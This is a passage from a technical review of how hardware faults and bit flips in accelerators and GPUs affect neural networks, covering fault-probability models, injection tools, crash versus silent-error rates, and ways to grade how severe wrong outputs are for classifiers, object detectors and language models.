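A permanent fault can affect every block that the faulty array computes, so the program has to simulate all of that array's work on the faulty circuit, which takes much longer than correcting one or two blocks. It also needs the assignment of blocks to arrays. Because so many assignments are possible (about $10^{46}$ in the earlier example with ten multiplications), Omland and colleagues give only a best case, in which the program uses the defective array with a probability of 7.5%, and a worst case, in which the probability is 94%.

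If only one array is defective, many of the assignments have the same effect, because all that matters is which quarter of each result that array computes, if any. That leaves five possibilities per multiplication and fewer than ten million for all ten, and an engineer could sample from them. But the engineer would still need to know how likely each possibility is, which depends on how the scheduler assigns work to the arrays. Omland and colleagues planned to add scheduling to their models so that they could replace the bounds with a single probability.

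In *DLAFI*, Sadati, Chan and colleagues (2025) model the scheduler that assigns operations to the units within a systolic array. Their tool runs about a thousand times faster than hardware simulation, which is fast enough to test object detectors and language models. They found that permanent faults did less damage in larger arrays, presumably because one faulty unit does a smaller share of the work. Jonckers and colleagues found that some registers were more vulnerable in larger arrays, but they studied brief bit flips, where the number of outputs that one wrong value can reach matters more.

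Sadati and colleagues also found that schedulers that balance the work between units can make a network less resilient. An unbalanced scheduler would do better if it left the faulty unit idle, though it could equally give that unit more work than average. On GPUs, scheduling seems to have a moderate effect. Limas Sierra, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (*Analyzing the Impact of Scheduling Policies on the Reliability of GPUs*, 2024) simulated five scheduling policies with permanent faults in the matrix-multiplication circuits. Some policies reduced the corruption by up to 22% on large GPUs. That is small compared with the more than twelvefold gap between Omland's bounds, although the two studies measure different things.

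Another option is to assume a random schedule. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi et al.) keeps the faulty GPU fixed throughout a training run but chooses the affected layer and block at random each time the defect causes an error. Every layer is equally likely to be chosen, which is reasonable because a language model's transformer layers have the same structure and take about the same time to run. This assumption may not suit an image classifier, whose layers can differ greatly in size and running time.

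### Which weights and activations a fault hits

Some tools skip the hardware model and flip bits directly in the network's weights and activations, choosing each with equal probability. In *Thales*, Tyagi and colleagues show that hardware faults don't hit these values equally often. They calculate the true probabilities with a method they call "probability transfer".

The possible places and times for a fault form a grid, with one row for every flip-flop in the accelerator and one column for every clock cycle. Each cell contains the bit that the flip-flop holds in that cycle, which might be part of a weight. If all flip-flops have the same raw fault rate, a random fault is equally likely to hit any cell, so the probability that it hits a particular value is that value's share of the cells. A value occupies more cells if more flip-flops hold it or if they hold it for longer.

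Tracking every cell would again require a slow circuit simulation. Accelerators reuse data so regularly, however, that a short formula is enough:

$$p(j) = L \times F \times \frac{1}{V}.$$

Here $p(j)$ is the probability that a fault hits value $j$, given that a fault has occurred. $L$ is the share of the running time spent on the value's layer, which Tyagi and colleagues estimate from the layer's share of the multiplications. $F$ is the share of flip-flops that hold values of the same type, such as weights or input activations. $V$ is the number of values of that type in the layer. The probability for a particular bit is $p(j)$ divided by the number of bits in the value. Flip-flops with higher raw fault rates get more weight.

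The paper illustrates this with a grid of 192 cells. The first layer takes two-thirds of the time, and a quarter of the flip-flops hold input activations, so the first layer's input activations occupy 32 cells. If there are eight of them (an invented figure), each occupies four cells and has a 2.1% chance of being hit. If the second layer has 16 (also invented), they occupy one cell each, and the chance falls to 0.5%.

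The differences are much larger in real networks. In YOLOv3, an object detector, a fault has a $1.61 \times 10^{-4}$% chance of hitting a given weight in the first convolution layer, but only a $2.67 \times 10^{-6}$% chance for one in the twelfth, about 60 times lower. Early convolution layers typically have few weights and reuse each of them many times, so each weight accounts for a larger share of the running time. (Such large differences also make uniform sampling inefficient, so Tyagi and colleagues sample the likelier fault sites more often.)

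Treating all values as equally likely to be hit undersamples layers that have few weights but take up much of the running time. In a hypothetical network, two layers each take half of the running time. The first has 1,000 weights, and a fault in one of them is harmful 4% of the time. The second has 99,000 weights, and a fault in one of them is harmful 1% of the time. A tool that picks weights uniformly would choose the first layer 1% of the time and estimate a harm rate of 1.03%. In hardware, half of the weight faults would hit each layer, and the harm rate would be 2.5%. If the second layer were the more sensitive one, uniform sampling would overestimate the harm rate instead.

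To estimate the damage, Tyagi and colleagues multiply $p(j)$ by the network's accuracy when a fault hits value $j$, and add up the results:

$$\text{accuracy given a fault} = \sum_j p(j) \times A(j).$$

They get $A(j)$ from the method of He and colleagues, which corrupts only the outputs that the hardware would have computed with the faulty value. The difference from the fault-free accuracy is a net loss, like the ResNet-50 figures above.

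#### How well the probabilities match the circuit

Tyagi and colleagues checked the method against RTL simulations of a systolic array with 32×32 multiply-accumulate units. They used the exhaustive test of one artificial layer described earlier and 332,000 random faults in layers from four real networks. The predicted and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the team compared totals for four groups (input activations, weights, output activations and control), not the probabilities of individual weights, and the totals depend mostly on how many flip-flops each group has. A separate result supports the assumption that all weights in a layer spend equal time in the flip-flops. The standard deviation of that time across 200,736 weights in one layer was only 0.025 clock cycles.

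The basic formula also assumes that the accelerator is almost fully busy. In tests on two complete networks, CifarNet and ResNet-18, only 26% and 37% of the hardware was in use. A fault in an idle flip-flop does nothing, so the basic formula made the networks look too vulnerable. Including the actual utilisation reduced the error in the predicted accuracy:

| Network | Error assuming full utilisation | Error with actual utilisation |
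|---|---|---|
| CifarNet | 4.34% | 0.70% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.35% | 1.58% |

These errors are relative to the accuracy itself, not to the drop in accuracy that faults cause, which is usually much smaller. For CifarNet, 0.70% is about 0.65 percentage points, so the estimate of the drop is off by 13% if the average fault lowers accuracy by five points, and by 65% if it lowers accuracy by one point. The test also used only 20 images, so it is weak evidence of how the method performs on a full test set.

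#### Why the estimated losses differ so much

On larger networks, the team compared its results with those of PyTorchFI, a common tool that injects faults uniformly in software. For AlexNet, accuracy dropped by 0.7% with PyTorchFI and 11.4% with Thales. For YOLOv3, the precision score dropped by 1.2 points with PyTorchFI and 8.2% with Thales.

Most of this gap comes from crashes, not from the unequal probabilities. In NVDLA, a fault in a global-control flip-flop usually crashes the accelerator, and Tyagi and colleagues count a crash as zero accuracy. PyTorchFI can't inject such faults because they don't correspond to any weight or activation. When the team left them out, Thales gave a slightly smaller loss than PyTorchFI for every network. The team thinks this is because PyTorchFI lets a corrupted weight affect every output that depends on it, whereas in hardware the flip-flop supplies the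 corrupted weight to only some of those outputs.

For silent errors in these networks, the standard software method was slightly pessimistic. For all failures together, it was far too optimistic.

The team also tried a version that used the correct fault effects, including control faults, but gave all fault sites equal probability. It overestimated the loss for every network, so equal probabilities can cause substantial errors on their own. Tyagi and colleagues explain that this version exaggerates the effect of control faults. This explanation is hard to follow, because a large network has far more weights than a small accelerator has control flip-flops, so a uniform draw over individual values should rarely pick a control fault. Perhaps the draw was uniform over types of flip-flop instead.

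How often faults cause a crash also depends on the chip. In RTL simulations of the systolic array, 4.8% to 7.1% of faults caused a crash, depending on the network. Control flip-flops make up 17% of that design, so most control faults did not cause a crash.

Unlike the method of Omland and colleagues, probability transfer covers only flip-flops and assumes that error correction protects all other memory, so it leaves out the small unprotected caches in the ResNet-50 test. It also assumes that data reuse is regular. Tyagi and colleagues note that this assumption fails for graph neural networks, where some values have many more connections than others and the accelerator may therefore use them more often.

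## Injecting errors into instructions, weights and activations

The methods described so far need a description of the chip, or at least of how it divides up the work. Manufacturers rarely publish one for a commercial GPU. Without it, an engineer can still run the network on the GPU and corrupt a value while the program runs. The value can be the result of a GPU instruction, or a weight or activation in the network. Both approaches are much faster than simulating a circuit, but neither can inject errors directly into every part of the chip.

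### Where the error enters

A GPU instruction performs one small step, such as adding two numbers or loading a value from memory, and usually writes its result to a register. An injection tool counts the instructions that the program executes, picks one at random, and runs the program up to that point. It then flips a bit in the register that the instruction has just written and lets the program continue. *NVBitFI*, NVIDIA's description of one such tool, notes that some tools have to recompile the program first, which is a problem when the source code isn't available.

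Many instructions calculate memory addresses or count loop steps, so flipping a bit in an instruction's result can crash the program as well as change a number. This method can't directly inject errors into circuits that hold no instruction results, such as the scheduler that decides which threads run next or the queues of waiting instructions. To imitate faults in those circuits, an engineer must already know how the faults affect the program.

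Most tools inject errors into weights and activations using hooks in PyTorch, a common neural-network library. A hook is a function that runs just before or after a layer. One hook can flip a bit in a weight before the layer uses it, and another can flip a bit in the layer's output before the next layer uses it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MRFI* that tools of this type generally don't model any specific hardware. They say hardware-level simulation takes tens to thousands of times the normal running time, whereas flipping a single bit through a hook adds very little.

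A hook can access only a layer's weights, inputs and finished outputs. It can't corrupt a partial sum, an address or a loop counter, so these studies produce almost no crashes.

The point where errors are injected also determines which occurrence term to use. A result for flipped instruction outputs has to be paired with the rate of wrong instruction outputs, and a result for flipped activations with the rate of wrong activations. The beam tests of GPU arithmetic measured roughly the first of these rates. Using the raw rate of particle strikes in either case would make the estimate too high, because the circuit masks some faults before they reach an instruction output or activation.

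### Early results on image classifiers

The classifier results quoted earlier come from Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They had no circuit description of an accelerator, so they matched each line of a software simulator to a hardware component and corrupted the values there. They covered the storage elements in the arithmetic units and the on-chip buffers, but left out control logic, logic gates and main memory.

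In their 2025 retelling, Li and colleagues set their results beside those of later studies. These are some of the probabilities that a fault reached the output:

| Network | Number format | Where the fault entered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 32-bit floating point | Flip-flops and buffers | 0.0162 |
| VGG16 | 32-bit fixed point | Layer outputs | 0.0104 |
| AlexNet | 8-bit integer | Layer outputs | 0.008 |
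| AlexNet | FP16 | Flip-flops and buffers | 0.0032 |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | Layer outputs | 0.0025 |
| A driving network | 32-bit fixed point | Layer outputs | 0.0009 |

All of them are below 2%, but the networks, formats and entry points vary together, so the table can't show which of these causes the differences. For Li's own networks, "reached the output" means the top label changed. The rate of label changes is the exposure term if the label is the only output anyone uses. If the class scores also count as output, that rate is already a harm rate, and multiplying it by a severity term for changed labels would apply the same discount twice.

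The 2017 experiment also roughly separates exposure from severity. In AlexNet with FP16, 19.4% of faults in the first layer altered values at the end of the network, compared with 1.6% of faults in the fifth. Yet first-layer faults rarely changed the label, because of the rescaling described earlier, so exposure was highest where severity was low. On average, only about 5.5% of the faults that reached the last layer changed the ranking of the classes.

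Li and colleagues say that 84.4% of faults disappeared before the last layer, but their figures for the five layers average 8.3% getting through, which would mean 91.7% disappeared. The 91.7% figure fits the rest of the paper better. Multiplying 8.3% by 5.5% gives 0.46%, fairly close to the 0.32% in the table, while the 15.6% implied by the first figure would give 0.86%.

Number format had a larger effect than the choice of network. In a fixed-point number, each bit position has a fixed value. The team compared two 32-bit versions, one with 21 bits before the binary point and one with five. Flipping the bit next to the sign changes a value by about a million in the first version and by 16 in the second. In CaffeNet, this flip changed the label 26.65% of the time in the first version and 0.22% in the second. When a format has far more range than the network needs, the extra range mostly allows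 larger errors.

Small networks can still be fragile in a narrow format. With a 16-bit fixed-point format, flipping a bit in the main on-chip buffer of the Eyeriss accelerator changed the label 69.7% of the time for ConvNet, which has five layers and ten classes, and 0.16% of the time for AlexNet. At the assumed raw rate of 20.49 FIT (faults per billion hours) per megabit, the 6.125-megabit buffer has about 125 faults per billion hours. These faults would therefore change ConvNet's label at a rate of 87 FIT, far above the car-safety limit of 10 FIT, and AlexNet's at 0.2 FIT.

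### Flipped instructions in language models

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, extended NVIDIA's tool to language models. They ran six small models on an A100 GPU, two each from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as silent data corruption if even one token (a word or part of a word) differed from the fault-free output, and counted crashes and hangs as detected unrecoverable errors.

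One flipped bit gave an abnormal outcome of either kind in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. The second figure is almost exactly what the first would predict if each flip acted independently:

$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 \approx 0.859.$$

The eight-fault runs therefore add little to the single-fault result, which is also the more realistic case for particle strikes.

Most abnormal runs were crashes, and the team traced over 90% of the crashes to errors such as invalid addresses, registers or operands. In one experiment with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, they found 200 silent errors. This appears to be the total for all six models; the wording is not entirely clear, but the team's results for individual bits fit that reading. If so, about 1.1% of flips caused silent errors.

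Wrong numbers caused 89% of these silent errors. In one case, a bit flip turned 0.2 into about $6.8 \times 10^{37}$, and the program used that value in later calculations. Wrong addresses caused the other 11%. For example, the GPU wrote a correct result to a wrong but valid memory address.

#### Crashes and the severity term

A crashed run has no output, so it doesn't belong in the exposure term that is multiplied by severity. If one in ten changed outputs were seriously wrong (an invented figure), the 1.1% rate of silent errors would give a harm rate of 0.11%. Using the 21.7% rate of all abnormal outcomes, including crashes, would instead give 2.17%, about twenty times too high.

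Crashes can still cause harm, but by another route, so they need a term of their own:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid f) = P(\text{silent} \mid f)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{silent}, f) + P(\text{crash} \mid f)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{crash}, f).$$

When a chatbot crashes, the user usually just has to try again. If a network steers a machine, even a 1% chance that a crash causes harm would add 0.21 percentage points to the probability of harm, nearly twice as much as the silent errors in the example.

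Crashes also hide silent errors when a run contains several faults. If each flip independently has a 20.6% chance of causing a crash and a 1.1% chance of causing a silent error, about 84% of runs with eight flips would crash and only 1.7% would finish with a wrong output. Going from one flip to eight would therefore raise silent errors only from 1.1% to 1.7% of all runs, but from 1.4% to about 11% of the runs that finish. Chai and colleagues suggest the same mechanism to explain why silent errors grew slowly in their results while crashes rose sharply.

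Mixing the two outcomes can also make studies seem to disagree. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each family had fewer abnormal outcomes. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found no clear effect of size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But Sun's team injected faults through hooks and measured accuracy, so their result does not cover crashes, which account for most of the abnormal outcomes in Chai's study.

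#### The peak at bit 30

Chai and colleagues made 500 runs for each bit position they tested. Fewer than 1% of flips in the low-order bits caused a silent error. At bit 30, the highest exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point number, the rate reached 23.4% for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. Flips in the sign bit next to it did far less damage.

Crashes depended much less on the bit's position, presumably because almost any wrong bit can ruin an address. About 17% of flips in the low-order bits led to a crash, compared with 18% to 30% in the highest bits. The lowest bit had an unusually high crash rate of 26.4%, perhaps because flipping it makes an even address odd, and GPUs reject addresses that aren't aligned to the size of the data.

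The experiments covered only every fourth bit up to bit 28, plus bits 30 and 31, so they could have missed other peaks. GPUs often pack two 16-bit numbers into one register, and bit 14, which was not tested, is then the highest exponent bit of one of them.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) did find the peak at bit 14 in FP16. It used a hook-based tool to test Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model answered 84.0% correctly without faults, but only 62.8% when bit 14 of an activation was flipped while the model was reading the prompt. Flips in random bits at the same stage lowered accuracy to 82.7%. One random flip in sixteen hits bit 14, and those flips alone would lower accuracy by 21.2/16, or about 1.3 points, which accounts for the entire loss from random flips.

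The other bit positions gave accuracies from 80.5% to 92.9%. The highest is almost nine points above the fault-free model's accuracy, so these figures are probably very noisy. The peak may also matter less for permanent faults, which hit the exponent comparatively rarely in Tung and colleagues' simulations.

Huang and colleagues rank integers as the most resilient number format, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, as many as the 32-bit format, so a flip can cause an equally enormous error. Because it has only 16 bits in total, a random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in 16 instead of one in 32. Consistent with this ranking, Sun and colleagues found that 4-bit and 8-bit integer versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all their accuracy after two flips in a weight, while the bfloat16 original did not.

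### Adding up instruction vulnerabilities

Random injection over a whole program spends most of its runs on the commonest instructions. Chai and colleagues tried a cheaper estimate. They measured the probability $v_i$ that a flip in instruction type $i$ causes an abnormal outcome, and weighted it by that type's share $p_i$ of all executed instructions:

$$V \approx \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Instruction types that hadn't been measured were assigned the average of similar types. Weighting instructions by frequency matters because the most vulnerable ones, which often calculate addresses, are rare in these models. Floating-point additions and matrix instructions are common and comparatively resilient.

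The estimate differed from the directly measured value by 29.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and by less than 24% for the other models, including less than 7% for GPT-2. These are relative differences, so an actual rate of 20% might be estimated as 26%. The estimates tended to be too high but mostly preserved the differences between models.

The team attributes the gap to dependence between instructions, which they say violates an independence assumption. This explanation is doubtful for runs with a single fault. If every executed instruction is equally likely to be hit, the weighted sum is exact however strongly the instructions depend on one another, because each $v_i$ already includes everything that happens after the flip. The formula does require each $v_i$ to come from the same mix of instructions, bits and inputs as the full test, because even within one type, an addition that computes an address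 is far more dangerous than one that computes a loop count that is never used again. The averages used for unmeasured types could break this condition, and so could random error in the measured ones.

### Splitting exposure by component

In another experiment, with 5,000 runs per model, Chai and colleagues compared the parts of the network. They recorded which component's output a fault had changed, and then how often the model's final output was wrong:

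| Component | Wrong final output, given that the component's output changed |
|---|---|
| Output layer, which scores the possible next tokens | Highest in every model; above 18% in Qwen3-0.6B |
| Attention and feed-forward layers | About 3% to 6% |
| Normalisation | Generally below 2% |

These figures are not exposure terms, because they leave out faults that disappeared inside the component. A fault has to change the component's output before it can silently change the final one, so the exposure term splits once more by the chain rule:

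$$P(C \mid f) = P(D \mid f) \times P(C \mid D, f),$$

where $D$ is the event that the component's output changes and $C$ is, as before, a change in the final output. The table gives only the last factor. Suppose that 5% of faults in the output layer change its output, but 50% of faults in normalisation do (both invented). The exposures would be 0.9% for an output-layer figure of 18% and 1% for a normalisation figure of 2%, so the large gap between the components would vanish. A figure for the whole model would also have to weight each component by how often faults hit it.

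Sun and colleagues measured both factors for the router, a small layer in some language models that chooses which of several alternative sub-networks, called experts, process each token. They flipped two bits in a router weight during a translation task. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and in 47.4% of those runs at least one output token changed. Multiplying the two gives 37%, which is a lower bound on the exposure term because a fault could also alter how much weight the chosen experts get without changing the choice. Translation quality fell by only about 2%, so many of the changed tokens probably did little damage. Router faults should also be rare, as Huang and colleagues note, because routers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters.

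### When the fault strikes

A language model first reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time. Huang and colleagues injected faults separately while the model filled the cache, while it produced the first token, and at a random later step. They tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks, and the models always output the highest-scoring token.

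On multiple-choice questions, the first token was the answer, so later faults had almost no effect. Faults in activations did the most damage at the first token, lowering average accuracy on BoolQ by 4.2 points. Programming tasks also depend on later tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models averaged 42.4% without faults, and activation faults had these effects:

| Stage | Accuracy loss (percentage points) |
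|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 2.25 |
| First token | 3.95 |
| A random later step | 0.44 |

The simple average of the three losses is 2.2 points. But particle strikes hit each stage in proportion to how long it lasts. If reading the prompt takes 100 milliseconds and each of 513 tokens takes 20 (invented timings), almost 99% of strikes come after the first token, and the weighted loss is about 0.46 points. The first token is by far the most sensitive step, but in a long answer it is too brief to have much effect on the expected loss.

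Like the ResNet-50 results, these are net changes in accuracy, so they can't be used as exposure terms. They also don't count runs in which the wording changed but the program still passed its tests.

### Weights, activations and error correction

A corrupted weight can do more damage than a corrupted activation because the model uses the same weight for every token. Sun and colleagues traced one example of each. The weight fault corrupted a whole column of the layer's output, with one entry for every token in the prompt, and the next layer spread the error everywhere. The activation fault at first affected only one token's row, and the normalisation step that followed masked it. Over more than 13 million injections, performance fell by 2.28% on average. The largest drop, 13.09%, came from weight faults in Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems.

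The accuracy losses from these weight faults apply mainly to memory without ECC and to the rarer errors that ECC misses. Huang and colleagues mostly flipped one bit, which ECC would correct in the GPU's main memory. When they flipped two bits in the same weight, Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 61.9%, compared with 64.0% after one flip. Sun and colleagues used only double flips for weights because ECC can't correct them. But ECC usually detects them, so most double flips in protected memory shouldn't silently corrupt the weights.

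## Judging how serious a wrong output is

To estimate the severity term from a fault-injection experiment, the engineer needs a rule for deciding which of the changed outputs are seriously wrong. Different rules can give very different answers. For image classifiers trained on ImageNet, almost every changed label is serious under one published rule, but only about a quarter are under another.

### Grading a wrong label

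Li and colleagues used four criteria for classifiers:

- The top label changes.
- The new top label was not in the fault-free run's top five.
- The top label's confidence score shifts by more than 10%.
- The top label's confidence score shifts by more than 20%.

For the ImageNet classifiers, all four criteria gave nearly the same probability, since most of the new labels came from outside the old top five and the confidence score usually changed by more than 20%. This is partly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A new label picked at random from the other 999 would fall outside the old top five 99.6% of the time. With ten classes, it would do so only 56% of the time, so the top-five criterion would exclude far more of the changes.

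None of these criteria depends on what the labels mean. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, graded label changes by how a self-driving car would react to them. They sorted the classes of ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes, into safety-relevant groups (people, two-wheelers, four-wheelers, large animals, buildings and so on) and a remainder, such as household objects and small animals. A mistake is safety-critical if it gives a safety-relevant object a label from outside its group. Under this rule, calling a bus a cab is harmless because the car brakes for both, but calling a bus an albatross is critical. Calling a flower a boy also counts as harmless because it only makes the car overcautious.

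The team flipped random bits in the layer outputs of 25 networks trained on these two datasets. On ImageNet, between 1% and 4% of the flips changed the label, and on average 26% of those changes were safety-critical. On CIFAR-100, the average was 37%. The team reports that these shares are 4.1 and 2.3 times as high as among the mistakes the networks make on working hardware, which puts the shares for ordinary mistakes at about 6.3% and 16%. Ordinary mistakes tend to involve similar things, such as a baby and a girl, whereas a fault can make a network label a tank as a clock.

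The paper concludes that faults can have up to four times the safety impact of ordinary mistakes, but this applies only to the severity term. ResNet-50 mislabels about 25% of ImageNet images without any fault. If 6.3% of those mistakes are safety-critical, that is about 16 in every 1,000 images. Injecting one fault into each of 1,000 runs would change about 17 labels, and about four of those changes would be safety-critical. In normal use, nearly all runs have no fault, so ordinary mistakes would outnumber fault-caused ones by a much wider margin.

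The 26% also depends heavily on the test images. About 30% of the ImageNet sample showed a safety-relevant object. If a fault replaced the label with a random one, slightly under 30% of the changes would be safety-critical, close to the measured 26%. A car's camera sees mostly roads, vehicles and people, so the severity term could be much higher there.

Some of the changes may not have been silent, either. The paper lists 58 fault-induced label changes for one ImageNet network, and in 17 of them the new label was "tench", the first class in ImageNet's list. Perhaps every score in those runs had become "not a number" and the software picked the first entry by default. If so, a simple check for invalid numbers would have caught these runs, and they would belong with the detected errors.

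*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar yes-or-no rule to traffic-camera images, but with different groups: vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians; other road users; and background. It counts a mistake as critical only if the mistake moves an object into a less vulnerable group. Labelling a car as a pedestrian is harmless under this rule, because it makes an automated vehicle drive more cautiously, but critical under Laskar's rule, because people and four-wheelers are in different groups.

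Geissler and colleagues also found that the severity term depended on whether the fault was in the weights or the activations. In ResNet-50, up to about 41% of the label changes caused by faulty weights were critical, compared with up to about 78% for faulty activations. Weight faults most often turned other objects into cars, which is usually harmless under their rule, whereas activation faults most often turned objects into background, which is always critical.

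### False and missing objects

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image, and a fault can add false boxes, remove real ones, or both. Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's quality, pools the boxes from all test images and ranks them by confidence. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hardware faults that matter* that this makes average precision a poor measure of fault damage.

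In one study, flipping one weight bit per image lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 89.4% to 34.4% on a set of driving images, even though only 3.2% of the images had corrupted results. Those images contained many false objects with very high confidence, which outranked real objects from all the other images. By contrast, flipping bits in the activations of the detector Faster R-CNN changed its average precision by less than 0.1%, even though 0.7% of the images lost about a third of their correct detections.

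Qutub and colleagues count an image as corrupted if the fault changes the number of false or missed objects in it, and then grade the damage separately. One of their measures is the share of the image that false objects cover, which can rank faults differently from a simple count. With activation faults, YOLOv3 produced an average of 333 false objects per corrupted image on a general set of photographs and only 36 on one set of driving images. But the false objects covered more of the image in the driving set, at 62.5% compared with 36.8%.

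A car's software usually tracks objects from frame to frame and can ignore one that appears only briefly. To find out which faults would get past this filter, the team ran YOLOv3 on 126 frames of video from a car's front camera, with one bit stuck at 1 throughout. They repeated this for 1,000 random faults in activations and 1,000 in weights. A false object counted only if it stayed in roughly the same place for at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, which is half a second of video. The probability of such a lasting "ghost" object was:

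| Area that the ghost must cover | Activation faults | Weight faults |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| More than 15% of the image | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Raising the threshold to 15% halves the probability for activation faults but hardly changes it for weight faults, because the ghosts from weight faults cover more than 83% of the image on average. Almost all of these ghosts come from one bit. If the highest exponent bit of a weight is stuck at 1, the probability of a lasting ghost is 96%. That bit is one of 32, so it contributes 3% (96% / 32), which matches the overall probability for weight faults.

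The team injected only bits stuck at 1 because changing a 1 to a 0 had no effect in earlier tests. If half of all stuck bits are stuck at 0 and do nothing, the probabilities in the table should be halved. Lasting missed objects were much rarer than ghosts. The team graded these missed objects by the share of the correctly detected area that disappeared.

The image area affected by an error is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Missing a distant child can be serious even though the child covers few pixels, and a false object in the sky matters less than one on the road. A false object that fills 83% of the image might even be less dangerous than a smaller one, since a basic plausibility check could reject it.

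### How much answers vary without a fault

Language models need a more careful fault-free baseline than classifiers do. Huang and colleagues turned off random word choice so that every difference between two runs would come from the fault. This may not be enough on a busy server, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, depends on the GPU model and on how many requests it processes together. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

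*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures this effect across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% in bfloat16 but barely varied in 32-bit arithmetic. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that up to 1.5% of test questions changed between right and wrong from one fault-free run to another on a task of sorting questions by type, and up to 9.8% on school maths problems, where the answers are longer.

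These changes are large compared with the effect of most single faults, so if an engineer runs the fault-free baseline and the faulty version in different batches, ordinary variation will look like fault damage.

### From changed answers to wrong answers

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, controlled for this variation and then measured how many changed answers were wrong. They ran the language model Qwen3-8B and flipped one bit in its key-value cache. The flipped value belonged to a block of instructions that came before every question, so the model used it for all of them. Repeated runs without a flip gave identical outputs, so any change came from the fault.

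They report three quantities, all measured only on questions that the model answered correctly before the flip:

- $T$ is the share of answers that changed in any way.
- $h$ is the share that became wrong.
- $h/T$ is the share of changed answers that became wrong.

In the terms used here, $T$ is the exposure term, $h/T$ the severity term and $h$ the harm rate. These are the results for flips in the highest mantissa bit, averaged over 30 random positions in the cache:

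| Task | $T$ | $h/T$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python programs | 0.13 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Trivia questions | 0.0053 | 0.59 | 0.003 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 0.64 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

The programming and trivia tasks have almost the same harm rate for opposite reasons. A program contains many tokens, so the flip has many chances to change one, but there are many correct ways to write the same program. A trivia answer is a few words long and rarely changes, but a change usually makes it a different answer. An engineer who measured only $T$ would conclude that the fault was about 25 times as damaging for programming as for trivia.

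Multiple-choice questions had by far the highest harm rate. The model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter, and the flip altered the text in nearly two-thirds of cases. Most of the altered answers still ended with the correct letter, but so many were altered that 3.8% of the answers that had been correct became wrong.

#### Which questions suffer

Almost all harmful changes occurred on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a fault. To find these questions, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each one 16 times with random word choice and no fault. They called a question fragile if at least one of the 16 answers was wrong. Only 11% of the trivia questions were fragile, but all 204 harmful changes occurred on them. In the multiple-choice task, fragile questions made up half of the cases and accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful changes.

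The likely explanation is that a small error acts much like a different random choice of words. It switches the model to another sequence of tokens at a point where two options were nearly tied. When the model answers a question reliably, most sequences lead to the correct answer, so usually only the wording changes, but on less reliable answers the switch can lead to a wrong one. The type of error seems to matter little. Flipping the sign bit changes a value far more than flipping the highest mantissa bit, yet it gave nearly the same results, with $h/T$ at 0.019 for programming, 0.60 for trivia and 0.062 for multiple choice.

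The harm rate of a given fault therefore depends on what people ask. In the multiple-choice task, 7.3% of correct answers to fragile questions became wrong, compared with 0.37% for other questions. Half of the questions were fragile, so the harm rate was 3.8%. If only 10% of a company's questions were fragile and the two rates stayed the same, the harm rate would be about 1.1%. The company could estimate its share of fragile questions without injecting any faults, if it can grade the answers.

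#### Comparison with a change of batch

Yamamoto and Matsuura also compared the flip with changing which requests the server processed together, which happens all the time in normal operation. In the multiple-choice task, changing the batch made 1.5% of the correct answers wrong, while the flip made 3.8% wrong, about two and a half times as many. The batch figure is rough because it corresponds to only about nine questions.

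In the programming task, changing the batch altered 11% of the programs, almost as many as the flip did, and made none of them wrong. This doesn't show that the flip was worse, because even at the flip's harm rate of 0.003, fewer than one of the 226 programs would be expected to become wrong.

Measuring only initially correct answers can also give a harm rate above zero when overall accuracy hasn't fallen. Suppose the model gets each question in a set right 70% of the time, and a fault has the same effect as asking again. Of the questions it answered correctly the first time, 30% will now be wrong. But 70% of the questions it first got wrong will now be right, so its overall accuracy stays the same. A harm rate of 0.038 therefore does not mean that accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

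#### Limits of the scoring

The severity figures depend on how strictly answers are marked. The trivia scoring accepted only listed answers, so it marked "Tamar River" wrong where the list had "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the changed answers themselves, $h/T$ for trivia fell from 0.59 to 0.47. In the multiple-choice task, 303 of the 659 harmful answers never closed the tag that marks the end of the answer. Software could detect the missing tag, which would leave a silent harm rate of about 0.021.

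The results cover one model and one set of instructions. The bits were chosen because flipping them rarely turns the text into nonsense, whereas flipping the highest exponent bit made the text nonsense at two of the three positions tested. The harm rate for random flips could therefore be quite different.

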